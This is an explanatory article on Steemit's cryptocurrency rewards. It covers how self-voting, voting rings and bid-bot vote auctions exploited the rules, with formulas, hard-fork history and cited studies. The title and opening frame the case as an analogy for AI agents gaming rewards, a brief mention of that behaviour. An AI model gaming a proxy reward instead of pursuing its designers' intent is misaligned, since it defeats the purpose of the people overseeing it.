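# Vote-Selling and Bid Bots on Steemit, and What They Show About AI Agents Gaming Rewards

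## How Steemit paid for posts and votes

Steemit is a blogging and social news website that pays people in cryptocurrency for writing posts and for voting on them. Much as on Reddit, members vote on each other's posts, and the posts with the most voting weight rise to the front page. The site keeps its posts, votes and payments on Steem, a public blockchain, which is a shared ledger that anyone can read and no single operator can secretly rewrite. Steem creates new units of its own currency, STEEM, every day, and most of them go to authors and voters. Daniel Larimer, a blockchain developer, and Ned Scott founded the company behind the site, Steemit, Inc. The blockchain's first block dates from 24 March 2016, and the first payouts followed on 4 July.

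Owners of STEEM soon found that they could vote for their own posts, sell their votes to authors and rent out their voting weight, and they wrote simple programs to do it around the clock. The ledger recorded all of this, so outside researchers could count it. Steemit is therefore a well-documented case of a problem that also occurs with AI agents, in which a system rewards something measurable, here votes, as a stand-in for what its designers want.

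### What the designers wanted

In *Steem*, the project's white paper, Larimer, Scott and colleagues (2016) complained that social media companies had earned billions from material their users wrote for free. They wanted to return much of that value to users, but it was hard to decide how much each person deserved with an unlimited number of contributors and no central editor. Asking readers to pay authors directly had worked poorly, because most posts are worth so little to any one reader that few people bother to tip.

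On Steemit, votes determine how much each post earns. A vote costs the voter nothing, because the money comes from the reward pool, the newly created STEEM that the blockchain sets aside each day for posts. The blockchain pays out the whole pool however people vote. The white paper describes this as changing the question from "Should we pay?" to "Whom should we pay?"

Larimer and colleagues also decided to pay voters, because they counted reading through new posts and picking out the good ones as work. On Steemit, anyone who votes on a post is a curator, and the post's curators share part of its payout.

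Most platforms give each user one vote, which encourages people to create Sybil accounts, multiple accounts that one person controls but that pose as separate people. Steem instead gives each unit of locked STEEM one vote, so empty accounts have no influence. The designers required locking because they reasoned that people who could not sell quickly would vote in ways that raised the currency's long-run value.

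Thelwall (2017) concluded in *Can Social News Websites Pay for Content and Curation?* that sociability had driven Steemit more than the quality of its content. The study examined 925,092 first posts by new members, up to July 2017. They earned one cent on average, and the most successful earned $20,680.83. Longer, warmer and more personal posts earned the most, and informational ones earned less. New members often use their first post to introduce themselves, which could explain this pattern, but later posts also tended to earn more when they were personal.

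### Stake and voting power

To vote with STEEM, an owner must lock it in their account, where it converts one for one into Steem Power (SP). Withdrawing it takes thirteen weekly instalments. Steemit's *Final Review of Steem Economic Changes* describes the reduction from the original 104 instalments in late 2016. The ledger records SP in units called VESTS, and one SP equalled about 2,000 VESTS in 2018.

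Each account also has voting power, which starts at 100%. Under the rules in force from June 2017, a full-strength vote uses about 2% of the account's remaining voting power, and the account regains 20 percentage points a day, up to 100%.

A vote adds rshares (short for reward shares) to a post, and rshares are what the post later trades in for money. Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, could find no formal publication of the reward rules, so they worked them out from the source code. For a single vote:

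rs = V × (vp × vw − 0.0049) / 50

Here rs is the number of rshares the vote adds. V is the account's effective VESTS, meaning those it owns, minus those it has lent, plus those it has borrowed. An account that owns 100 VESTS, lends 50 and borrows 30 votes with 80. Current voting power is vp, and vw is the strength the voter chooses for this vote, both as fractions between 0 and 1. Dividing by 50 makes a full vote worth about 2% of the account's VESTS. The 0.0049 is a small constant in the code that takes half a percent off a full vote and matters only for very weak votes.

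If an account with 10 million VESTS (about 5,000 SP) votes at full strength with full voting power, its vote adds 199,020 rshares. A second full-strength vote immediately after adds about 195,000, because the first vote lowered voting power to 98%. A half-strength vote cast at full voting power would add 99,020.

An account can vote more often, but it gains almost nothing by doing so. Ten full-strength votes a day use about as much voting power as the account recharges. If it casts forty a day, its voting power settles at around a quarter of the full level, and each vote counts for about a quarter as much. Either way, the account hands out rshares worth about 20% of its VESTS per day. Splitting the stake among several accounts does not raise the total.

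Larimer and colleagues intended this limit partly to guard against bots. Because a person can read only so many posts in a day, they regarded faster voting as "a sign of automation and potential abuse". The limit restrains bots that vote very often, but it has no effect on a bot that votes ten times a day, as a person might.

### From vote to payout

A post collects rshares for seven days. The blockchain then converts them into a share of the reward pool, which took in about 53,800 STEEM a day in August 2018. According to the August 2017 revision of the white paper, *Steem* (2017), 75% of all newly created STEEM went to people posting, voting and commenting. The blockchain keeps a running total of recently rewarded rshares, which decays slightly with every block, and pays each post according to its rshares' fraction of that total. A post therefore competes with posts paid on earlier days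 as well as those paid on the same day.

If payouts are proportional to rshares and all holders of SP use all their voting power, an account with 1% of the voting stake produces 1% of the rshares and so directs 1% of the pool. That is 538 STEEM a day, or about 54 for each of ten full votes. Li and Palanisamy converted currencies at the median rate for January to August 2018, about $2.50 per STEEM. At that rate, the account directs about $1,345 a day. If half of all stake goes unused, the same account directs 1,076 STEEM a day, because the pool still pays out in full.

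Until August 2019, the basic split gave 75% of a post's payout to its author and 25% to its curators, the accounts that voted for it, so the 538 STEEM would become 403.5 for authors and 134.5 for curators. By default, authors received half of their share as SP and half as Steem Dollars, a token that Steem's designers meant to keep worth one US dollar.

The curators' quarter went disproportionately to those who voted early. Li and Palanisamy give the reward for one curator as:

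cr = 0.25 × pr × (√(B + rs) − √B) / √T × min(t / 30, 1)

In this formula, cr is the curation reward and pr is the post's whole payout. B is the number of rshares the post had before this curator voted, rs is the number that vote added, T is the post's total at the end of the seven days, and t is the number of minutes between publication and the vote.

The square roots reward people for voting on a post before others do. For example, a post might end with 100 units of rshares and earn 40 STEEM, of which 10 go to curators. Two curators who each add 25 units help the author equally, but the first to vote gets (√25 − √0) / √100 of the curators' share, or 5 STEEM, while the last gets (√100 − √75) / √100 of it, or 1.34 STEEM.

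On its own, this would have favored bots, which can vote within seconds of publication. The final term, the early-vote penalty, was added to offset that advantage. A curator who voted one minute after publication kept a thirtieth of the reward, one who voted after fifteen minutes kept half, and one who waited thirty minutes or more kept all of it.

The forfeited part was added to the author's reward, so authors who voted for their own posts the moment they appeared lost nothing. Voting first also gave them an advantage in earning curation rewards from later votes. In September 2018 a rule change returned the forfeited money to the pool and shortened the penalty window to fifteen minutes. Steemit's *Steem Velocity Hardfork* gives the authors' unfair advantage over other curators as the reason for redirecting the money.

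### The reward curve

The explanation so far assumes that payouts are proportional to rshares, but they were not in Steemit's first year. The reward curve is the function that converts a post's rshares into its claim on the pool, and its shape determines how profitable it is to concentrate votes on one post.

Vandeberg, who was Steemit's senior blockchain developer, explains the difference in *Reward Curve Deep Dive* with two imaginary authors, Alice and Bob. Alice's post has 10 rshares and Bob's has 5. Under a linear curve their claims are also 10 and 5, so Alice earns twice as much as Bob. If the running total of claims was 1,000 beforehand, it is now 1,015, and from a fund of 1,000 STEEM Alice gets 9.852 and Bob gets 4.926. (Vandeberg's post states a fund of 100 STEEM, but its payouts fit a fund of 1,000.)

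Under a squared curve, the claims become 10² = 100 and 5² = 25. Vandeberg sets the running total at 5,000 for this case, and the new posts raise it to 5,125. Alice now receives 19.512 STEEM and Bob 4.878, so she earns four times his reward with twice the votes. The blockchain launched with a steeper cubed curve, which the developers replaced with the squared one before the first payouts.

Larimer and colleagues chose a steep curve because, when payouts are proportional to votes, every holder does best by voting for themselves. If everyone does so, the rewards reach nobody new and the currency never spreads. They called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by defecting but everyone loses if all defect.

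Suppose 100 holders have equal stakes, and 99 vote for the same excellent post while one votes for their own. Under a linear curve, the lone voter's post gets 1% of the pool. Under a squared curve, its claim is 1 against 99², or 9,801, so it gets about a hundredth of 1%. Voting with the crowd then starts to look attractive, at least to a holder who can expect a share of what the crowd's post earns.

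Stakes were never equal, so large holders took a disproportionate share of the pool. Suppose one holder has 10% of the stake, ninety others have 1% each, and everyone votes for a separate post. The large holder's claim is 10 squared, or 100, and the other ninety together have 90, so the holder with a tenth of the stake takes more than half of the pool. *Potential Payout Changes with HF 19 Launch* states that a user with 1,000 times the voting power had 1,000,000 times the influence.

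The designers conceded in their white paper that squaring gives large holders even more reason to vote for themselves than a linear rule would, and that it rewards groups who all vote for one post and divide the proceeds. They expected two things to deter large holders from doing this: posts with many votes attract attention, so others can vote them down, and large holders have the most to lose if the currency collapses. Larimer and colleagues compared a large holder who games the votes to a chief executive who stops paying salaries to pocket the profits and ends up owning a worthless company.

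By early 2017 many users wanted a flatter curve. Steemit had written the code for one but held it back because of "game theoretic challenges that haven't been fully modeled", according to its *Update on Simplicity*. Within months the company went ahead anyway. In *Proposing Steem Equality 0.19.0 as the Next Fork*, Vandeberg argued that a linear curve would spread rewards more evenly and give everyone influence in direct proportion to their stake.

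Some of the replies were sceptical. One user pointed out that the proposal did not address the reasons for having a steep curve. Another objected to a companion change that made each vote about four times as strong. A full vote had previously used only 0.5% of remaining voting power, so using the daily budget took about forty votes, and a self-voter needed many posts to vote on. Under the new setting ten votes would be enough, so this user expected much more stake to go into self-votes.

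Both changes took effect on 20 June 2017. Steemit's *HF19 "Equality" Coming Soon* (2017) promised less inequality and said that the new rules would still discourage Sybil attacks. It is hard to see how the linear curve could do that. Under the squared curve, splitting 10 rshares equally between two posts gave a claim of 25 + 25 = 50 instead of 100, so hiding a large stake behind many small accounts and posts reduced its claim on rewards. The linear curve removed that penalty. Vandeberg later acknowledged this, and Steemit tried a compromise between the two curves in 2019.

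When Steemit revised its white paper in August 2017, it kept the paragraph on the prisoner's dilemma but removed the squared reward curve that was meant to solve it. That left only downvotes and the self-interest of large holders as solutions.

### Downvotes, delegation and hard forks

A downvote removes rshares from a post and returns the lost reward to the pool for others. Larimer and colleagues expected people to downvote out of envy, like crabs in a bucket that pull down any crab about to climb out. They wrote that abuse only had to stay rare enough that people still had a reason to do real work. They did not expect downvotes to end abuse, and they did not think that should be the goal.

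Delegation lets an owner of SP lend the voting weight of that SP to another account while keeping the SP. In *Consensus Reached for Hardfork 17+18!*, Ned Scott urged large holders to use delegation to "sponsor the best curators and content creators you can find". The loan covers only votes on posts. Team VIVA, a witness on the network, explained at the time that the owner keeps the right to vote for witnesses.

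Witnesses are the elected accounts that produce Steem's blocks, 21 in each round. They also decide on hard forks, which are changes to the blockchain's rules. In 2018, a hard fork took effect once 17 of the 21 witnesses had adopted the new software.

These are the rule changes that matter most for the history of vote-selling:

- **4 July 2016:** The first payouts take place, under the squared curve.
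- **Late 2016:** The time needed to withdraw SP falls from 104 weeks to 13, and the creation of new STEEM slows to 9.5% a year.
- **30 March 2017 (Hard Forks 17 and 18):** Delegation begins. Every post now has a single payout after seven days, with no upvotes in the last twelve hours, so that nobody can slip in a large vote when it is too late to answer it. A penalty on authors who post many times a day disappears.
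- **20 June 2017 (Hard Fork 19):** The linear curve replaces the squared one, and a full vote uses 2% of remaining voting power instead of 0.5%.
- **25 September 2018 (Hard Fork 20):** The early-vote penalty window shrinks from 30 minutes to 15, and the forfeited rewards go to the pool instead of the author.
- **August 2019 (Hard Fork 21):** Authors and curators now split payouts equally, users get a separate allowance for downvotes, and a new curve pays less to posts with few votes, as Steemit's *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?* sets out.

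## Self-voting and voting rings

Steem's rules let people vote for their own posts. A self-vote is a vote for a post by any account the voter controls. An author may think their post deserves the vote, but a self-vote paid the voter much more than a vote for somebody else's work, whatever the post contained.

### What a self-vote earned

Let V be the payout that a vote adds to a post, and let c be the fraction of payouts that goes to curators. Curators as a group receive a fraction c of the money they direct to posts, so an honest vote earns the voter cV on average. (Until September 2018 the average was slightly lower, because curators who voted too early forfeited rewards to authors.) A self-voter is both author and curator, so they collect the author's share, (1 − c)V, and the curator's share, cV, for a total of V. Self-voting therefore pays 1/c times as much as honest voting, or four times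 as much when c is 25%.

The account with 1% of the voting stake directs 538 STEEM a day. It keeps about 135 STEEM if it votes honestly and all 538 if it votes for itself, a difference of about $1,000 a day at the 2018 exchange rate.

The quality of the post doesn't affect this calculation. An account can vote only once on a given post, so someone who wants to give themselves ten full votes a day needs ten things to vote for. This is easy to arrange because the blockchain treats comments the same way as posts, and a one-word comment is enough.

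Since cV is only an average, a skilled curator can beat it by finding good posts early. Under the linear curve and the square-root formula for curation rewards, someone who casts the first vote on a post, and waits long enough to avoid the early-vote penalty, earns c × √(T / rs) times V, where rs is the size of their vote and T is the post's final total. To match a self-vote, they must find a post whose final total is 1/c² times rs, or sixteen times their own contribution.

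To earn as much from voting for other people's posts as from self-voting, a small holder whose vote is worth five cents has to be the first to vote for a post that ends up earning 80 cents. The 1% account, whose full vote is worth about 54 STEEM, has to be first to a post that earns about 860 STEEM, and do so ten times a day. The people with the most influence over the pool were therefore the least likely to match their self-voting income by picking good posts.

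A self-vote could also return more than V because authors had a head start, which *Blockchain Update 3*, an announcement of the rule changes planned for 2018, promised to remove. Suppose a post ends with 100 units of rshares and earns 40 STEEM, and the author cast the first 25 units on publication. The author receives the author's share of 30 STEEM and half of the curators' 10, for a total of 35. Without the self-vote, the post would have earned 30 STEEM and the author 22.5, so a vote worth 10 STEEM brought the author an extra 12.5.

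Mosteiro (2018), in *Financial Incentives in Crowdsourced Content Curation*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, calculated what self-voting was worth over a year. A full-strength self-vote at full voting power pays SP × D / 50. D is a blockchain-wide value that depends on the amount of STEEM in the pool, the number of rshares it is split across, and the number of VESTS in one SP. Mosteiro queried the blockchain for 21 to 25 July 2018 and found D to be 0.0032. An account that votes every 144 minutes casts 3,650 such votes a year. If its owner reinvests everything, the account ends the year with (1 + D/50)^3650 times its starting SP.

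Mosteiro puts the self-voter's gain at 19%, but the printed formula and value of D give about 26%. The calculation probably counted only the author's three quarters of each payout, which gives the lower figure. On the same inputs, an honest curator of average skill would gain about 6%. With the small interest that all SP earned, that roughly matched the currency's growth of about 9% a year at the time, while the self-voter's gain was well above it.

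The estimate assumes that D stays constant and that nobody downvotes the self-voter, and it measures the gain in SP, not dollars. Mosteiro points out that if most holders voted this way, the site would lose value and the price of STEEM could fall, and does not claim that self-voting is the best long-run strategy. The thesis measures how profitable self-voting was but not how many people did it.

### Rings under the squared curve

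The ratio 1/c holds for a linear reward curve. Steemit used a squared curve in its first year, so one unit of rshares added 1 to an empty post's claim on rewards but 199 (100² − 99²) to the claim of a post that already had 99 units. A small holder who voted alone for their own post therefore got almost nothing.

Small holders could do much better in a voting ring, a group of accounts that regularly vote for one another regardless of content. Suppose ten holders can each add one unit of rshares. If each votes for their own post, each post has a claim of 1. If all ten vote for the same post, its claim is 10², or 100, and they can divide the money or take turns as the author, so each member gets the equivalent of 10. A ring of n equal members multiplies each member's income by about n, as long as the ring is small compared with the whole pool.

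Larimer and colleagues had foreseen voting rings. The reward curve paid more when people voted for the same posts, whether those posts were good or bad, and ten people can more easily agree on a list of names to vote for than on which of the day's posts is best.

The linear curve of June 2017 ended the advantage of voting in a ring. Ten units on one post now had a claim of 10, or 1 per member, the same as each member would get alone.

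A voting ring was still useful as a disguise, because anyone who checked a member's voting record would see votes for other people. Mosteiro describes how one person could build a ring alone by opening several accounts, delegating SP among them and having them vote for one another. Separate people also had enough reason to form rings, and Mosteiro found nothing in the protocol that limited either kind. The thesis does not estimate how many rings existed.

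### Hiding under the linear curve

The linear curve also let an owner scatter self-votes without losing any rewards. The 1% account could cast ten votes a day on its own posts, each worth about 54 STEEM, where anyone could see them. Or its owner could spread the stake over 100 accounts and have each of them vote for ten of its own comments a day. Those 1,000 comments would earn about half a STEEM each, for the same daily total of 538 STEEM.

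Under the squared curve, scattering the votes this way would have cost the owner 99% of the money. If each of the ten large votes is one unit, the ten posts have a combined claim of 10 × 1², or 10. A thousand votes of a hundredth of a unit, each on a different post, have a combined claim of 1,000 × 0.01², or 0.1.

Mosteiro gives the fee for opening an account as 0.1 STEEM, so the owner in this example would earn back the cost of 100 accounts in about half an hour. Trafalgar, the pseudonym of a large holder who campaigned for new rules, wrote in the comments under *Help Fix Steem's Economy!* (2018) that nothing prevented them from opening hundreds of accounts a month and collecting rewards on small comments all over the site, because "You can't downvote what you can't detect in a cost effective way".

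Within days of the change to the linear curve, a commenter under *Curation Report (End-June) [with observations on HF19]* (2017) described a user who openly voted for their own comments, most of them spam, at 100% strength and occasionally for other people's at 1%. The commenter had tried downvoting the spam at 1 or 2% strength but was getting almost no help, and when others objected, the user flagged them. This is one person's complaint about another, so it cannot show how common the behavior was, but it does show that at least one user found the method almost immediately and that a public record of it was not enough to stop them.

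Stake-weighted voting did not prevent any of this. It stops people from using fake accounts to add votes, but self-voters don't need extra votes because they can direct to themselves whatever share of the reward pool their stake controls.

A ban on self-votes would have been easy to evade, since an owner could write from one account and vote from another. Some users proposed instead that repeated votes for the same author should count for less and less. Vandeberg raised two objections in reply to one of them in the comments under *Reward Curve Deep Dive*. If it takes n authors to avoid the penalty, a self-voter can keep all their stake in one account, write from n + 1 others and spread the votes among them. The rule would also punish honest authors who had loyal readers. The user accepted the first objection but thought the rule would still hinder ordinary vote-trading circles and give people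 a reason to read unfamiliar authors.

### Why honest voters gave up

This is the prisoner's dilemma that Steem's designers had warned of. If every holder of voting stake votes only for themselves, the account with 1% of that stake receives 538 STEEM a day, and its share stays at 1%. Self-voters then gain only what they take from outsiders with no voting stake and from authors who would otherwise have earned something.

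If 75 of 100 equal accounts vote for themselves and 25 vote honestly, each self-voter adds 538 STEEM a day to their holdings and each honest voter adds about 135. New STEEM dilutes everyone's holdings equally, so the honest voters help pay for the self-voters' income, and their influence over the reward pool shrinks every day.

In *Help Fix Steem's Economy!*, Trafalgar, writing as an insider, says that holders who support good work give up 75% of their returns. Trafalgar compares the rules to a law that pays people $1,000 every time they defecate in the street, a problem nobody would try to solve by appealing for better manners. Trafalgar likewise blames Steemit's trouble on its rewards rather than on greed or bad culture, because "You get the behavior you reward the most on here."

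By the following year Trafalgar was openly self-voting. Trafalgar (2019), in *EIP FAQ*, explains why fighting the practice seemed pointless. Canceling Trafalgar's rewards with downvotes would cost someone about $200 a day in lost income. The canceled rewards would go back to the pool, so an honest holder could give up $6,000 a month and see at least three quarters of it go to other self-voters and vote-sellers. If anyone persisted, Trafalgar could sell votes to bid bots instead and be largely safe from attack.

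In a reply under the post, Trafalgar wrote that many holders, including Trafalgar, had voted honestly around the time of Hard Forks 17 to 19, but that the honest voters then left or gave in: "most of us capitulate and choose to just maximize our own stake". Another reply says that voting for a good post feels like taking cash from one's wallet and handing it to the author. Trafalgar was unwilling to give up voting income while holders of 75% of active stake kept theirs, but preferred a system in which nobody had to make that choice, and expected to vote honestly again once the rules changed.

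This account comes from a participant with money at stake. Trafalgar profited from self-voting and was campaigning for changes that included a larger share for curators, which large holders would collect. A commenter under *Help Fix Steem's Economy!* accused Trafalgar and a fellow campaigner, Kevin Wong, of using their position to raise their own returns. Another, under *EIP FAQ*, rejected the incentives as an excuse, writing that dishonest behavior is dishonest whatever the motive.

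Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Anyone can check the fourfold gap from the reward rules. The 75% figure comes from unnamed "estimates" and combines self-voting with vote-selling. The story of honest voters giving up one after another fits the dates, but it rests on memory, and several things changed at about the same time. Delegation arrived in March 2017, and in June the linear curve arrived together with votes four times as strong. Trafalgar's recollection is not enough to separate their effects. Steemit's developers came to share the diagnosis. Steemit's *Improving the Economics of Steem* lists self-voting first among the problems to solve and says that the team more or less agreed with Trafalgar's proposal.

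### What selfish voters do to the ranking

Votes on Steemit also decide which posts people see, so self-voting can make the front page worse as well as divert rewards. *A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2019) uses a mathematical model to test how well the voting system ranks posts and how badly selfish voters distort the ranking. Mosteiro, a co-author, had sketched a similar game in the thesis but had not run it.

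The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any voting rule with at least three possible outcomes, in which no single voter dictates the result and chance plays no part, sometimes gives voters a reason to vote against their real opinion. Kiayias and colleagues conclude from this that no worthwhile system for voting on posts can rule out strategic voting. But the theorem doesn't determine how large the incentive is, and Steem's designers chose to pay self-voters four times as much as honest curators.

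In the model, players vote on a fixed list of posts. Each player likes each post to some degree between 0 and 1. A post's ideal score is the sum of these numbers over all players, with each player counted equally. A perfect system would rank the posts by their ideal scores.

Players see only part of the list at a time. An honest player picks their favorite among the posts nearest the top that they have not yet voted on, and votes for it with a strength equal to their liking. The post gains score in proportion to the player's SP and remaining voting power, and the list is sorted again as votes come in. Voting power drains and recharges as it does on Steem. One round lasts three seconds, the shortest interval between two votes, so a week has 201,600 rounds. Honest players spread their votes evenly over the week to avoid wasting voting power.

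Kiayias and colleagues then prove that, even when every player is honest, unequal amounts of SP mean that the wrong post will finish on top for some list of posts. Suppose a rich player has 2 SP and a poor player has 1 SP. The rich player likes post A fully and post B a quarter as much, while the poor player fully likes B and doesn't like A at all. B has the higher ideal score, 1.25 against 1. But votes are weighted by stake, so A wins with 2 × 1 = 2 against B's 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 1 = 1.5.

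The result shows that stake-weighted votes don't reliably reveal what most readers like. A defender of Steem could reply that the system is working as intended, since its designers wanted stake to count and the ideal score ignores stake.

If all players have equal SP, the final order is correct for any list of up to 70 posts. The limit is 70 because the voting power used in a full vote takes 2,895 rounds to recharge, a little under two and a half hours, so a player can cast at most 70 votes at full power in a week. With 71 posts or more, players cast some votes at reduced power, which puts the wrong post first for some lists. Steemit had far more posts than this. In Thelwall's study, new members' first posts alone amount to roughly 13,000 a week.

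These are worst cases, and the theorem does not show how often they occur. The group ran simulations in which all players had equal SP and liked each honest post to a random degree. With 270 honest players and 70 posts, the list improved very slowly for most of the week and reached the ideal order only at the end. With 300 players and 100 posts, only the first three posts were in the right order when voting closed.

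Another simulation had 100 honest players, 100 posts and a ring of between 1 and 100 selfish players, who voted only for one particular post. Kiayias and colleagues chose conditions that worked against the ring. Nobody in the model liked its post, the post started at the bottom of the list, and there was enough time for every vote to be cast at full power. Small rings did not move the post up the list, but at a cutoff of about half as many selfish players as honest ones, it quickly rose to the top.

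The set-up determines the cutoff. An honest player likes a post by 0.5 on average, so 100 honest players give a typical post a score of about 50, and chance puts nearly all posts between about 43 and 57. Each ring member votes at full strength, which adds 1 to the score. A ring of 40 therefore still ranks near the bottom, and a ring of 60 ranks above everyone else.

A much smaller ring should have been enough on the real site. Each honest player in the simulation voted on every post, while real readers spread their votes over many thousands of posts and left most with very few. Stake was also very unequal, so a single rich member could have as much voting power as many smaller accounts.

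Kiayias and colleagues also measured how many posts at the top of the list were in exactly the right order. By this measure, a single selfish player ruined the result almost completely. The 2018 preprint of *A Puff of Steem* had described the damage differently, as setting in sharply above a certain number of selfish players. The measure is very strict, since one swap near the top destroys the score, and two closely matched posts can swap places because one player did not vote on them. The number of places the ring's post gained is a better guide to what readers would notice.

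Kiayias and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their work. Their selfish players promote a single post, although a real ring would gain from promoting several. Selfish behavior appears only in the simulation, not in the theorem. In the model, fake accounts cost nothing and all posts exist from the start, whereas on Steemit new ones appear constantly. Most importantly, the players earn no money, so the model can't be used to estimate how many people would choose to join a ring. The researchers conclude only that self-voting, because it is profitable, may harm the quality of the ranking.

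## Bid bots: how votes were auctioned

Self-voters had to keep writing posts and comments to vote on, and anyone who checked their voting records could see that they were voting for themselves. Selling votes solved both problems, because the buyers did the writing and the seller's votes went to other people.

### From random votes to auctions

In *Let's talk about voting bots*, Steve Palmer, an IT professional who blogs on Steem, remembers Randowhale as the first pay-per-vote service. A whale, in Steemit slang, is an account with a very large stake. In 2017 an author could send Randowhale half a STEEM or half a Steem Dollar (SBD), with a link to a post in the memo field, and one of its accounts would vote for the post. The operators didn't guarantee the size of the vote. In *@randowhale 101* they wrote that they aimed to make each vote worth more than the payment, even after curators had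 taken their share, and that they mixed in a few much larger votes for fun.

The price later rose to 1 STEEM or SBD. *How to Use @randowhale!* offered a vote of random strength between 2% and 5% for that amount, with no refunds. One user replied, "let's gamble one time". At these prices authors wanted more votes than Randowhale could cast, and they often found it "sleeping", the operators' word for pausing to recharge voting power.

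A developer with the username inertia then wrote *Dr. Otto* (2017), a bot that let buyers set the price. Inertia described it as "my take on implementing a @randowhale bot" and gave the code away. Users were testing it by 1 July 2017, eleven days after the linear reward curve took effect. Dr. Otto sold shares of a single vote to everyone who sent money during a fixed period. Users called accounts that ran such auctions bid bots.

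The auction depended on the linear reward curve, which let a bot split its vote among buyers without reducing the vote's total value. Under the squared curve, splitting the vote equally among ten posts with no other votes would have cut its total claim on rewards by 90%.

### One round of bidding

A round of a typical bid bot works like this:

1. Authors send the bot STEEM or SBD, each with a link to the post they want it to vote for.
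2. The bot checks the bids against its rules, such as a minimum payment or a maximum age for the post. Depending on the operator, it refunds invalid bids or keeps them.
3. If several bids name the same post, the bot adds them together.
4. After about 2.4 hours the bot's voting power is back at 100%. The bot divides one full-strength vote among the posts in proportion to the bids, and a new round begins.

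The round takes 2.4 hours because an account needs that long to recharge after a full vote. In *drotto*, the program's instructions, inertia gives an example in which Alice bids 4 SBD and Bob bids 2, so Alice gets a vote of 66.66% strength and Bob gets one of 33.33%. An operator could also run shorter rounds with weaker votes, such as a 50% vote every 1.2 hours or, at the extreme, a 3.13% vote every 270 seconds. According to *A Review of Steem Bot Tracker*, some bots with more than a million SP used shorter rounds because one full vote from them was so large.

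Suppose a bot's full vote adds 100 to the payouts of the posts it supports, with 75 going to authors and 25 to curators. If the authors' bids total 60, they get back 1.25 for each unit they paid. If the bids total 100, they get back 0.75 per unit. They break even when the bids total 75. Everyone in a round gets the same rate of return.

Nobody knows the total until the round closes. Say Alice has bid 12 of the 60 so far and would get back 15. Just before the deadline, Bob bids 40, which raises the total to 100. Alice now gets 12% of the vote instead of 20%, and her reward drops to 9. Bob gets back 30, so he loses 10, and his bid turns everyone else's profit into a loss.

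An author who only wanted the payout would not bid as Bob did. With 60 already bid, a late bidder makes the most money by adding about 7, and any bid above 15 loses money. If n authors all bid to maximize their own profit and all know the numbers, their bids add up to 75 × (n − 1)/n. Ten such authors would bid a total of 67.5 and share a profit of 7.5, and fifty would bid 73.5. Competition should therefore remove most of the profit without making the bidders lose money overall.

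### Late bids and bluffs

In practice, bidders lost money in many rounds. *Bid Bots Demystified and Reasons Why You Probably Shouldn't Be Using Them* (2017), by the travel blogger Adonis Villanueva, describes one round at a bot named @pushup. With 17 minutes left, there was room for another 9.89 SBD in profitable bids. That room was gone by the last 70 seconds, but people kept bidding. Buyers stood to lose 2.37%, then 3.77% a few seconds later. In another round that Villanueva found, a bid of 100 SBD would have returned 70.65 SBD.

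Some of these losses came from people reacting to the same information at once. If bids total 60 and three authors each add 10 in the final minute, each expects a total of 70 and a small profit, but the total is 90 and everyone loses a sixth of their money. In *Tips For Increasing Profits (Or Reducing Losses) On Your Bid-Bot Use*, the user lexiconical, who had campaigned against bid bots before using them, blamed most losses on last-second bidding. Countdown timers could be off by up to 90 seconds, and payments took time to reach the bot. Lexiconical also saw buyers who had apparently forgotten that curators take a quarter.

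Other late bidders could pay more for a vote than everyone else and still break even. Until September 2018, the blockchain gave authors the curation rewards that voters forfeited by voting early, so an author could publish just before a round closed and have the bot vote a minute later. If nobody else voted, that author collected about 99% of the value the vote added, instead of 75%, and could profit from a round in which everyone else lost nearly a quarter of their bids. Lexiconical called bidding this way "rude but technically possible".

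Buyers disagreed about when to bid. In *BidBots*, rentmoney advised readers to wait until minutes before bidding closed, while lexiconical wanted bids in at least three or four minutes before then. A late bidder knows more about the total than an early one, but loses that advantage when everyone waits. A commenter under *Steem Robots* suspected that some bots, already at full voting power, delayed their votes until more bids arrived.

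Inertia also had to add code to handle bluff bids, which are meant to mislead others into avoiding a round. A large bid makes a round look unprofitable and keeps competitors away. If the bot later rejects and refunds that bid, the bluffer loses nothing and can use a smaller, valid bid to share the vote with fewer people.

Buyers could follow the bidding on the Steem Bot Tracker, a public website built by a developer with the username yabapmatt, although *Why Using Bid Bots Is Becoming Unprofitable on Steemit* reported that many did not know it existed. When yabapmatt built the site in October 2017, there were five or six bid bots. About five months later, *Steem Bot Tracker – Major Code Refactor* (2018) reported that there were almost a hundred, and that about 2,500 people used the site each day. The site listed the value of each bot's vote, the bids so far, the time remaining and the largest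 bid that would still make a profit. It at first estimated many bots' bids from transfers to their accounts, which yabapmatt admitted was never very accurate. It later required bots to publish the bids they had accepted, which should also have made bluffing harder.

Yabapmatt also wrote bid-bot software. To protect buyers, *Post Promoter JavaScript Voting Bot* (2018) let an operator limit the total bids in a round to a multiple of the break-even value, which is the amount the vote pays authors. If a vote pays authors 75, a limit of 1.1 caps bids at 82.5, so buyers lose at most about 9%. A limit of 0.9 caps bids at 67.5 and guarantees buyers a profit of about 11%. The software refunded any bid that would exceed the limit, and later versions could move it to the next round.

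Another setting protected sellers when there were too few bids. *Post Promoter* (2021), a later copy of the software, let operators cap buyers' profit. If bids totaled only 30, a full vote would return 2.5 for each unit bid. With a 10% cap, the bot would vote at 44% strength and pay authors 33. The weaker vote took only about an hour to recharge, so the next round could start sooner.

Not every operator wanted such limits. Yabapmatt wrote that an overbid round was good for the bot's owner in the short term but would drive customers away. A commenter under *Dear the greatest bid bot owner on Steemit* thought some owners preferred the confusion because it brought them revenue.

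By then some of the buyers were also programs. A service called @bid.bot took money from authors, watched the other bots' auctions and bid at the last minute when it found a profitable round. Its customers could choose how much profit to aim for and wait up to three days for a vote, as the user scrooger explained in *The new Bot on the block*.

### What a seller earned

Selling a vote can earn its owner as much as self-voting, which earns the full payout V that the vote adds. The buyer receives the author's share, (1 − c)V, and breaks even by paying that amount for the vote. The seller also collects the curation reward, cV, for a total of V. If c is 25%, the seller gets 0.75V from the buyer and 0.25V from curation.

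For the account with 1% of the voting stake, this means 403.5 STEEM a day from buyers and 134.5 from curation, or the same 538 it could make by voting for itself. If buyers overbid, it earns more. For a vote worth 100:

| Total bids | Buyers get back per unit paid | Seller's income, including curation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.50 | 55 |
| 60 | 1.25 | 85 |
| 75 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 82.5 | 0.91 | 107.5 |
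| 100 | 0.75 | 125 |

The last column is calculated using an average curation reward. A bot that votes too soon after publication loses part of that reward to the author, but an author who expects this can afford to bid more.

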